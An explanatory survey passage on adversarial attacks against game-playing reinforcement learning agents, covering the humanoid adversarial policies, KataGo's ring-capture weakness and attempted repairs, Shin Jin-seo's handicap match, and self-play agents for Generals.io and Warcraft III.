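Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained adversaries to beat the simulated humanoids and ants that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. Those agents had practised for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and received reward only for the final result. Training one took about eight hours on four processor cores.

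| Game | What the victim has to do | What happened against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Run past a blocker to the finish line | The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker |
| Kick and Defend | Score a penalty against a goalkeeper | The adversary did better than normal goalkeepers against the median victim |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the opponent falls | One victim fell over in 88% of games; two others lost 62% and 45%, less often than to normal opponents |
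| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged bodies | The adversary did poorly |

In the first two games, the adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the victim stumbled or fell, often without any contact. In Sumo Humans, an agent that falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring and waited for the victim to try to tackle it and fall.

The jump from 47% to 86% also shows that the runner and the normal blocker were not in equilibrium despite training together, since only the blocker's policy changed.

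Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victim lost simply because a body on the ground was out-of-distribution for it. They used two simpler opponents, one that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the two sumo games, so an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to confuse the victim there, and the adversary had to find particular positions that did. In Kick and Defend, however, the random and motionless goalkeepers won 30% to 50% of games, so at least some of those victims often failed to score even without skilled opposition.

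The next experiment showed that the victim lost to the adversary because of what it observed of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" runner, whose input always showed the opponent in a typical starting position. The masked runner did worse against a normal blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had been exploiting the same information that helped the runner in ordinary games.

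Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of the victim's input. The opponent's position contributes 24 numbers to that input if it is a humanoid and 15 if it is an ant, and the adversary was much weaker in the ant version of sumo. This is weak evidence at best, since a four-legged ant is presumably also harder to knock over.

Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner by training it further against the adversary. The adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. A second runner, trained against both, forgot less, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. They then froze the repaired runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip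 over them.

Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the new adversary had to touch the runner to win. They proposed repeating the procedure with many adversaries. But their victims were clumsy, and most people could easily run past someone lying on the floor. The experiments did not show whether a far more skilful agent would have the same kind of weakness.

### KataGo and its search

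In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row.

Go should favour a robust agent because it has simple rules, no hidden information and only two players, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. KataGo had also trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a graphics processor used in data centres.

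KataGo's network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses them in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. To add a position, the search walks down the existing tree. From each position x where KataGo is to move, it takes the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

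Here V(c) is the average estimate for the positions already examined after c, π(c) is the network's probability for c, S is the number of positions examined below a point in the tree, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours promising moves that have rarely been tried. For the opponent's turns, the search picks the move that looks worst for KataGo, with the same preference for rarely tried moves. Each walk counts as one *visit*. KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

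This kind of search suits an opponent who thinks like KataGo, but it is a poor way to find KataGo's mistakes. If the adversary assumed good replies, any trap that a good player could avoid would look worthless. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search so that, on the victim's turns, it picks a reply at random using the probabilities from the victim's own network. This requires access to the network's outputs, but not to its parameters.

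Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random parameters, partly so that training would find weaknesses in KataGo instead of producing another strong Go player. Because the adversary would at first have lost every game against the full KataGo, it began by playing an early version from KataGo's training and moved to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it reached the latest version, they gradually gave KataGo more search.

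### The first attack and the scoring objection

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after only 20.4 GPU-days of training. It claimed one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, far ahead by human judgement, passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the computer scored it as a win for the adversary.

The result depended on how computers score Go. Human players agree at the end which stones are "dead", meaning their owner couldn't save them, and remove those stones before counting. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computer programs commonly use, every stone on the board counts as alive. The adversary's scattered stones therefore kept the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. Some people objected that KataGo had passed because it had learned, or been configured, to play like a human.

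Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off all of KataGo's options for human-style play. KataGo had also trained under these rules, and its network receives the rules as input. KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that these rules made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ only in details that shouldn't matter here. So KataGo did lose under rules it had trained on, but the attack reveals little about how well it understands the rest of Go. The attack also won only 15% of games when KataGo searched even a little, at eight visits per move, though a slower version that also simulated KataGo's search won 88%.

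Wang and colleagues stopped this attack with a simple rule that prevented KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside territory that was already safely its own. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. To look for weaknesses other than passing, they trained another adversary against the version with the new rule.

### Capturing a ring

The second adversary found a weakness that has nothing to do with scoring. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop, then captures the whole group. A simplified position shows the idea, with X for the adversary, O for KataGo and dots for empty points:

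```
. X X X X X X X .
X O O O O O O O X
X O X X X X X O X
X O X . X . X O X
X O X X X X X O X
X O O O O O O O X
. X X X * X X X .
```

The adversary's inner group is safe because KataGo would have to fill both empty points inside it to capture it, and the rules don't allow it to play on either one while the other is open. KataGo's ring surrounds this group, but other X stones surround the ring. The ring has one liberty left, at the star, and if the adversary plays there, it captures all 20 stones.

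A human player would notice the danger many moves before the capture and connect the ring to safe stones or capture some of the stones around it. KataGo usually does neither, and it estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. Often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of KataGo's own training. It used 600 visits per move in the following tests:

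| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096, without the passing rule | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

If the rules favor neither side, a 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability with 4,096 visits was at least 0.946 out of 1. Rerun's results gave about the same bound for OpenAI Five.

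More search helped KataGo, but it isn't a practical defense. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer, and the adversary still won 72% of games. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even at the low end KataGo would lose more often than it wins. Search probably helps so little because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe, most continuations look fine until the search is deep enough to reach the capture.

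### Strong against KataGo, weak against amateurs

Wang and colleagues put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month, and even novices could beat it. It wins against KataGo only because KataGo makes one enormous mistake. The adversary's results were best at 128 to 600 visits, and searching more than that didn't improve them.

The weakness is common among Go programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. These rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo, and a player of its general strength should never beat either program.

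People can use the attack much more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games on KGS against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same idea to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

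KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it or used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their work. Years of use by strong players are poor evidence that an agent has no serious flaw. Finding this one took thousands of GPU-days, but once it was known, a person could exploit it without further computation.

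### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal responses to two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the loop was closed in one and open in the other. The responses were almost identical through the 25th layer, but in the 26th a few groups of units responded very differently. Later training against the attack changed the same units, which suggests that they contribute to the mistake.

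One possible cause is the type of network. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Its developer suggested that it might have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this idea by training a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. With 32,768 visits per move, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

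An adversary fine-tuned against the new program still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits per move by capturing a ring of stones. Even the original adversary, which hadn't trained against this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution therefore isn't necessary for the mistake, although a larger transformer might avoid it.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. An agent that plays only copies of itself may never see a ring attacked this way, so it may never have to learn to judge one correctly. But Tseng and colleagues didn't train a comparable program by a different method, so their experiments can't separate the effects of self-play from those of deep learning in general.

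### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. He later added positions that people had found online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning and lost all 50 games of one test. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired versions. The retrained adversary still captured rings, in a slightly different way, and won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

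Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of this training. They also tried a more thorough defence of their own, similar to what Gleave and colleagues had proposed. For nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo. In each defensive round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play.

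| Version of KataGo | New adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Offers KataGo a bad exchange ("gift") | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Captures a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Captures a larger, elongated ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
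| After nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |

The *gift* attack was new. The rules of Go forbid a move that recreates an earlier position, which stops players from repeating the same captures forever. The adversary set up a position in which KataGo gave up two stones and then needed to take one back. The rule forbade that capture, so one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids. The exchange would have gained KataGo nothing even if the capture had been legal.

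After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, given enough search. But what it had learned didn't carry over to small variations in the rings' size, their location, or the stones inside them. Humans find these differences subtle and can defend against all of them about equally well, whereas each variation was a partly new problem for KataGo.

The defences were more successful than the win rates alone suggest, because they increased the computation needed to beat an agent that uses plenty of search. The separately trained adversary in the last two rows used less than 5% as much computation as its victim, but it almost never won once KataGo had 4,096 visits. The original adversary had won 97.3% of games at that setting. The final adversary from the nine rounds often won at high search, but it took 26% as much computation as the victim's entire training. Tseng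 and colleagues set a second standard, that an agent shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, and none of the three defences met it. A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

The nine rounds spent 18 times as much computation on finding attacks as on defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a way to produce many different attacks with less computation might eventually make KataGo secure. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning during an attack. All of these attacks relied on a frozen victim that repeated the same mistake game after game, whereas a person who had lost one ring of stones would watch for the next.

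Other training methods might avoid the weakness. Tseng and colleagues mention PSRO, described earlier, and DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego designed to approximate an equilibrium. Ding's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning*, develops Nash-DQN, a method with a similar aim for two-player video games.

### Attacking a team

KataGo's opponents see the whole board, but players in Dota 2 or StarCraft II see only part of the map. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks still work when the victim is a team and the attacker often can't see all of its members. They used two small games, Predator-prey and World Communication, in which groups of simple agents compete.

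The method divides the task by how many members of the victim team an attacker can see. Against a team of N agents there are N + 1 cases, from none to all, and the method trains a separate policy for each. Rare cases provide few examples, so the method also shares experience between similar cases. During a game, the attacker switches to the policy for the number of victims it currently sees.

These adversaries did better than ones trained with Gleave and colleagues' method. Ma and colleagues also tried three defences. Training the victims against the adversary wasn't enough to stop the attack, and fine-tuning them or having them use several policies weakened it only moderately. Ma and colleagues recommend replacing a team's policies from time to time to give an attacker less time to study any one of them. The results show that limited sight and teamwork don't prevent such attacks. But the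 games are far simpler than Dota 2, so the results don't show how hard it would be to attack an agent like OpenAI Five.

### A professional beats KataGo with a head start

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game series against KataGo in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published that September, describes him as the first human to defeat KataGo. This is wrong, since Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo years earlier with the ring attack. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) claims only that Shin was the first to win an official match under this tournament's handicap format.

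The handicap was two stones, worth about 18.5 points. KataGo's own kind of analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before the first move. That figure assumes near-perfect play afterwards, and many experts would have counted even one win as a success. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives the results:

| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
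| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on a computer with four graphics cards and had to move within 20 seconds. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo could reportedly consider about 26,000 variations in that time.

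Shin had studied KataGo for months, but according to accounts of the match, his approach was very different from Pelrine's. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead by securing territory. In the second game, he followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. He departed from his plan once, when he had time to spare, and cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two. None of the accounts mentions a ring or suggests that he used the known weakness, so the match doesn't show whether KataGo still has it.

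Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones and won by making it blunder, which shows how badly KataGo can play in positions it misjudges. Shin's wins show how well a top professional can defend a lead, since he received two stones and made few mistakes.

Shin did notice one limitation in KataGo, which seemed "too perfect" to him because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A human player who is losing may try an unsound move and hope that the opponent answers it badly. Self-play rewards such moves less, because the agent's copies usually find the right answer. In an interview with Kyunghyang Shinmun (*2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*), Shin said that defending wouldn't be enough in a game without a handicap, where he would have to return to his usual fighting style and create complications.

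## Generals.io and Warcraft III: agents trained on one machine

Some recent agents for real-time strategy games needed far less computation to train than KataGo or OpenAI Five. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes an agent for the browser game Generals.io that trained by self-play for 36 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor, an H100. In October 2026, a hobbyist presented an agent for Warcraft III that had trained on a desktop computer. The rules of Generals.io are simple enough that one can calculate when a sacrifice is worthwhile, which is much harder in Dota 2 or StarCraft II.

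### The rules of Generals.io

In the two-player game, each player starts with one base, called a *general*, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. A player wins by capturing the other's general. About a fifth of the cells are mountains, which neither player can cross.

A turn lasts one second and gives each player two moves. A move sends either half of the units on a cell, or all but one, to a neighbouring cell. If enemy units are there, the two armies cancel one for one, and the larger army holds the cell with its remaining units.

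A general produces one unit per turn, and each cell a player owns gains one unit every 25 turns. The map also has 9 to 11 neutral *castles*, each defended by 40 to 50 units. A captured castle produces one unit per turn.

Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and units.

### When a castle pays for itself

A player who takes a castle with 45 defenders loses 45 units and gets one back per turn, so recovering the loss takes 45 turns. For other castles, it takes between 40 and 50 turns. Until then, the player has a smaller army than they would have had without the castle.

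An attack during this period can succeed because of the purchase. The table shows which attacks end differently because the player bought the castle, assuming that 60 units would otherwise have defended the general and that the castle's new units can reach the general in time.

| Turns after the capture | Change in the defender's army | Attacks with a different result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −45 | 16 to 60 units now succeed |
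| 8 | −37 | 24 to 60 units now succeed |
| 20 | −25 | 36 to 60 units now succeed |
| 45 | 0 | None |
| 100 | +55 | 61 to 115 units now fail |

The purchase is also hard to hide, because the scoreboard shows the buyer's army shrinking while the opponent's doesn't. The generals start at least 15 steps apart, so an opponent who knows where to go and has an army ready at home can arrive in about eight turns, when the buyer is still 37 units short.

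Early in the game, capturing empty land is better than capturing castles. Twenty-five ordinary cells produce as much as one castle, and capturing them takes 25 moves but uses up no units, since the units left on each cell still belong to the player. Castles become more attractive when the nearby land runs out. In an example position from Straka and Schmid, one player has captured two castles while the other has expanded into empty land, and the player who expanded can now capture the opponent's base in two moves.

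A castle also has to be captured early enough to replace the units lost in taking it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) replayed 10,000 ranked games to check their simulator. These games lasted about 194 turns on average. In a game of that length, a 45-unit castle captured after turn 149 produces fewer units than were lost capturing it.

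### Imitation, self-play and a reward for being ahead

Straka and Schmid began with 347,000 recorded games. In many of them the players did nothing, and a network trained on these games learned to do nothing too. The researchers kept 16,320 games that had at least one strong player and trained a network for three hours to predict the players' moves. Straka (2026) writes in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* that this network already ranked among the top 150 players.

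The researchers then improved the agent with PPO. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without discounting. Plain self-play raised the agent to about the top 100, but it always converged to the same style of gathering an army and attacking, and it never bought castles. Experienced players could defend against the attack and win later.

To change this, Straka and Schmid added a shaped reward based on a *potential* φ, a number that is high when the agent is ahead:

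φ = 0.3 φ_land + 0.3 φ_army + 0.4 φ_castle

Each term is the logarithm of the agent's total divided by the opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. When a move changes the position from s to s′, the agent receives an extra φ(s′) − φ(s). Over a whole game, these differences add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If the final potential is set to zero, the sum is −φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting position, whatever the agent does. The extra reward therefore can't change which policies are optimal, a guarantee that OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers lacked.

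The shaped reward can still affect what an agent learns in a limited time. Suppose both players have 100 units and one castle, and the agent spends 45 units on a second castle. Before scaling, the castle term rises by 0.4 × log 2 = 0.28 and the army term falls by 0.3 × log(100/55) = 0.18. The agent gets a small net reward immediately, long before the castle has produced 45 units, and loses it by the end of the game. Straka found that different weights produced visibly different players: some expanded more, some hoarded units and some favoured castles. The first agent's castle purchases are therefore poor evidence that self-play discovers investments without help.

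Finally, the agent trained against a pool of three earlier versions. When it won 45% of its games against them, a copy of it replaced the oldest. The threshold was below half because the old versions always played their most probable move, while the agent in training sampled its moves from its policy.

Straka and Schmid compared the stages over 2,000 games per pair. The shaped agent beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of games, and the agent trained with the pool beat the shaped one in 70.2%. But training with the pool brought no improvement against the original imitation network, a more distant opponent, which both the shaped and pool-trained agents beat in 73.6% of games.

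The final agent played 4,700 games against people and ranked among the top 25 players, but it won only about 10% of its games against the top five. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest hand-written program at the time. Straka and Schmid describe the agent's rank as the top 0.003%, which can't be right for a ladder with thousands of players. They probably meant a fraction of 0.003, or 0.3%.

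### Feints, timed captures and moves for later

Straka and Schmid noticed several habits the agent had learned. When two armies approached each other, the agent often stepped sideways or made another unexpected move to get around the opponent. Straka and Schmid call some of these moves feints and say that even top players don't move this way.

The agent also captured enemy cells just before the unit increase that comes every 25 turns, which almost immediately gave it the units those cells would have produced for the opponent. A cell captured one turn after the increase produces nothing for another 24 turns. This habit needs little foresight because the reward comes within seconds.

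Other moves took longer to become useful. During a fight, the agent sometimes made a move far from it to prepare for later. This was a small sacrifice, because the move used half a turn that could have gone into the fight. The agent also kept small islands of cells inside enemy territory and launched surprise attacks from them.

The evidence for all of this is a handful of selected replays. Straka and Schmid don't report how often the distant moves were useful. To measure their value, someone could replay the same positions with these moves replaced by a pass and compare win rates.

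### Stuck between mountains

In a very small number of games, the agent got stuck in dead ends between mountains. In others it focused on one activity, such as attacking, defending or taking castles, and neglected the rest. In one replay it began capturing castles while under attack.

Missing information could cause such mistakes. Unlike OpenAI Five, which had an LSTM, the agent had no learned memory. Instead, its input included a few hand-picked facts about the past, such as castles it had found, cells it had explored and the last seven moves of each side. It had no record of when it had last seen an enemy army or how large that army was. The agent could therefore fail to account for an army that had disappeared from view.

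This explanation doesn't fit the dead ends well, because an army leaves at least one unit on every cell it crosses, so the way back normally stays visible. Straka and Schmid instead blame a lack of look-ahead and the convolutional network's difficulty in calculating distances. The training procedure may also have contributed. Self-play changed only the last layers of the network, so the part that processes the map kept what it had learned from human games. Strong players presumably get stuck rarely, so those games contained few examples of how to get out.

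The recorded failures would be a good place to start separating these causes. If the attacking army was visible when the agent went for a castle, missing memory can't explain the mistake. For the remaining cases, one could train two new versions from the same starting point:

- One gets the missing facts as additional input but no extra training. If it stops making the mistake, the agent lacked memory.
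- The other keeps the old input but practises from positions like the failures, as KataGo did with the ring attack. If this version improves, the agent lacked training.

A third version could train the whole network, to see whether the frozen layers were to blame.

The 2026 agent doesn't settle the question because it differs from the first agent in too many ways. Its input includes the last known size of each enemy army and how long ago the agent saw it. It uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network. The published settings also imply that it collected about 80 billion training examples, compared with 143 million for the first agent.

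### A successor without human games

For this second agent, Straka and colleagues dropped the human games, the shaped reward and the opponent pool. The agent trained for seven days on four H200 GPUs, playing only against its current version. An untrained agent moving at random hardly ever finds the enemy general on a full map, so the researchers first placed the two generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the starting distance as the agent improved.

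During its two months on the public ladder, the agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player ever, 189–67, and another top player, shimatetsu, 32–18. Its losses aren't necessarily signs of a flaw, because even perfect play loses some games when information is hidden.

The new agent is better evidence than the first that self-play can find a strong strategy from wins and losses alone. Its result also supports Straka's view that the first agent's constant attacking was a *local optimum*, a style that no small change improves, and that with more experience the agent would have moved past it. In a smaller experiment, shaped rewards gave a lead of 150 Elo points after one day but only 90 after two, so they may mainly save time. Straka and colleagues don't measure how well the new agent times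 its castle purchases.

Straka adds that discounting future rewards would have distorted the agent's play, because a losing agent could reduce its penalty by stalling and a winning one would take unnecessary risks to collect its reward sooner.

The second Generals.io agent succeeded with plain self-play, without the league that made AlphaStar's agents much harder to exploit. It used parameter averaging as a protection instead. The network that played on the ladder was a running average of the parameters from roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Straka and colleagues suspect that this preserves skills against opponents that the newest version no longer meets. The idea resembles fictitious play, although fictitious play averages policies rather than parameters. At the end of training, the averaged network was 32 Elo points stronger than the newest one, which corresponds to winning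 about 55% of games against it.

A high rank also doesn't show how exploitable the agent is. The two top players had an unusually good chance to find a weakness, since they faced the same frozen network again and again, yet the agent still won 12 of the 15 games they played after the two-month period. That is encouraging, but KataGo also did well against strong players for years before adversaries trained against it exposed its weaknesses. Straka and colleagues tested their agent in ladder games and against older programs, but did not train an adversary against it. Such an attack would take fairly little computing time, because their public simulator can run 40 million game steps a second on one processor.

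Other programmers have built on the published code, and Straka writes that his agent has since dropped to second place. Arnold (2026), in *Generals bot competition*, reports finishing third of 116 in the one-week round of a 2026 competition for Generals.io programs, with little background in multi-agent learning.

### Warcraft III and the "insane" opponent

Like StarCraft II, Warcraft III is a commercial strategy game with bases, armies and hidden information. Its hardest built-in opponent, called "insane", sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that on 18 October 2026, a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented an agent that beats this opponent in 90% of games. The agent receives numbers such as unit positions and health instead of the screen image, which saves a lot of computation.

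Voss calls the method self-play, but the agent also trained against the built-in opponent. The system kept adjusting that opponent's income so that the agent won about half of their games, which kept the two evenly matched, as self-play does. The final agent wins 90% of games against an opponent with double income, so its training opponent probably received more than double by the end.

But a script with more resources builds more units while following the same rules, whereas a copy of the agent changes its strategy as the agent improves. The agent can therefore learn to exploit the script's fixed habits, much as an adversary does with a victim whose policy is frozen. The script also contains strategy that people wrote, so the agent didn't learn entirely from self-play. Voss doesn't say how the training games were divided between copies and the script.

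The agent had therefore already practised against the opponent it beat 90% of the time. Such win rates can be misleading. In Generals.io, an earlier agent called HASP won 77% of its games against Flobot, a hand-written program used in its training, but Human.exe beats both HASP and Flobot nearly every time. OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent also beat scripted bots while still playing poorly against people.

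The number of test games matters too, and Voss doesn't give it. Nine wins in ten games would be consistent with a true win rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, while 90 wins in 100 would narrow the range to 82–95%. Beating an opponent with double income suggests that the agent manages its economy and army well, but games against people who can study it would be a better test of robustness.

### Where matches against professionals stand

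The Dota 2 and StarCraft II matches against professionals described earlier were short, and most restricted the heroes, maps or races. The longest was the 20-game series against ROA-Star. They therefore don't show whether a learned agent can win a long series against a well-prepared opponent in the full game. Clearer results have come from games with simpler rules. Mithraaaa's 256 games make Generals.io one of the best-tested cases. In July 2025, an agent called Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer. It won 15, drew four and lost one, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Training cost a few thousand dollars, according to its developers' paper, *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025).
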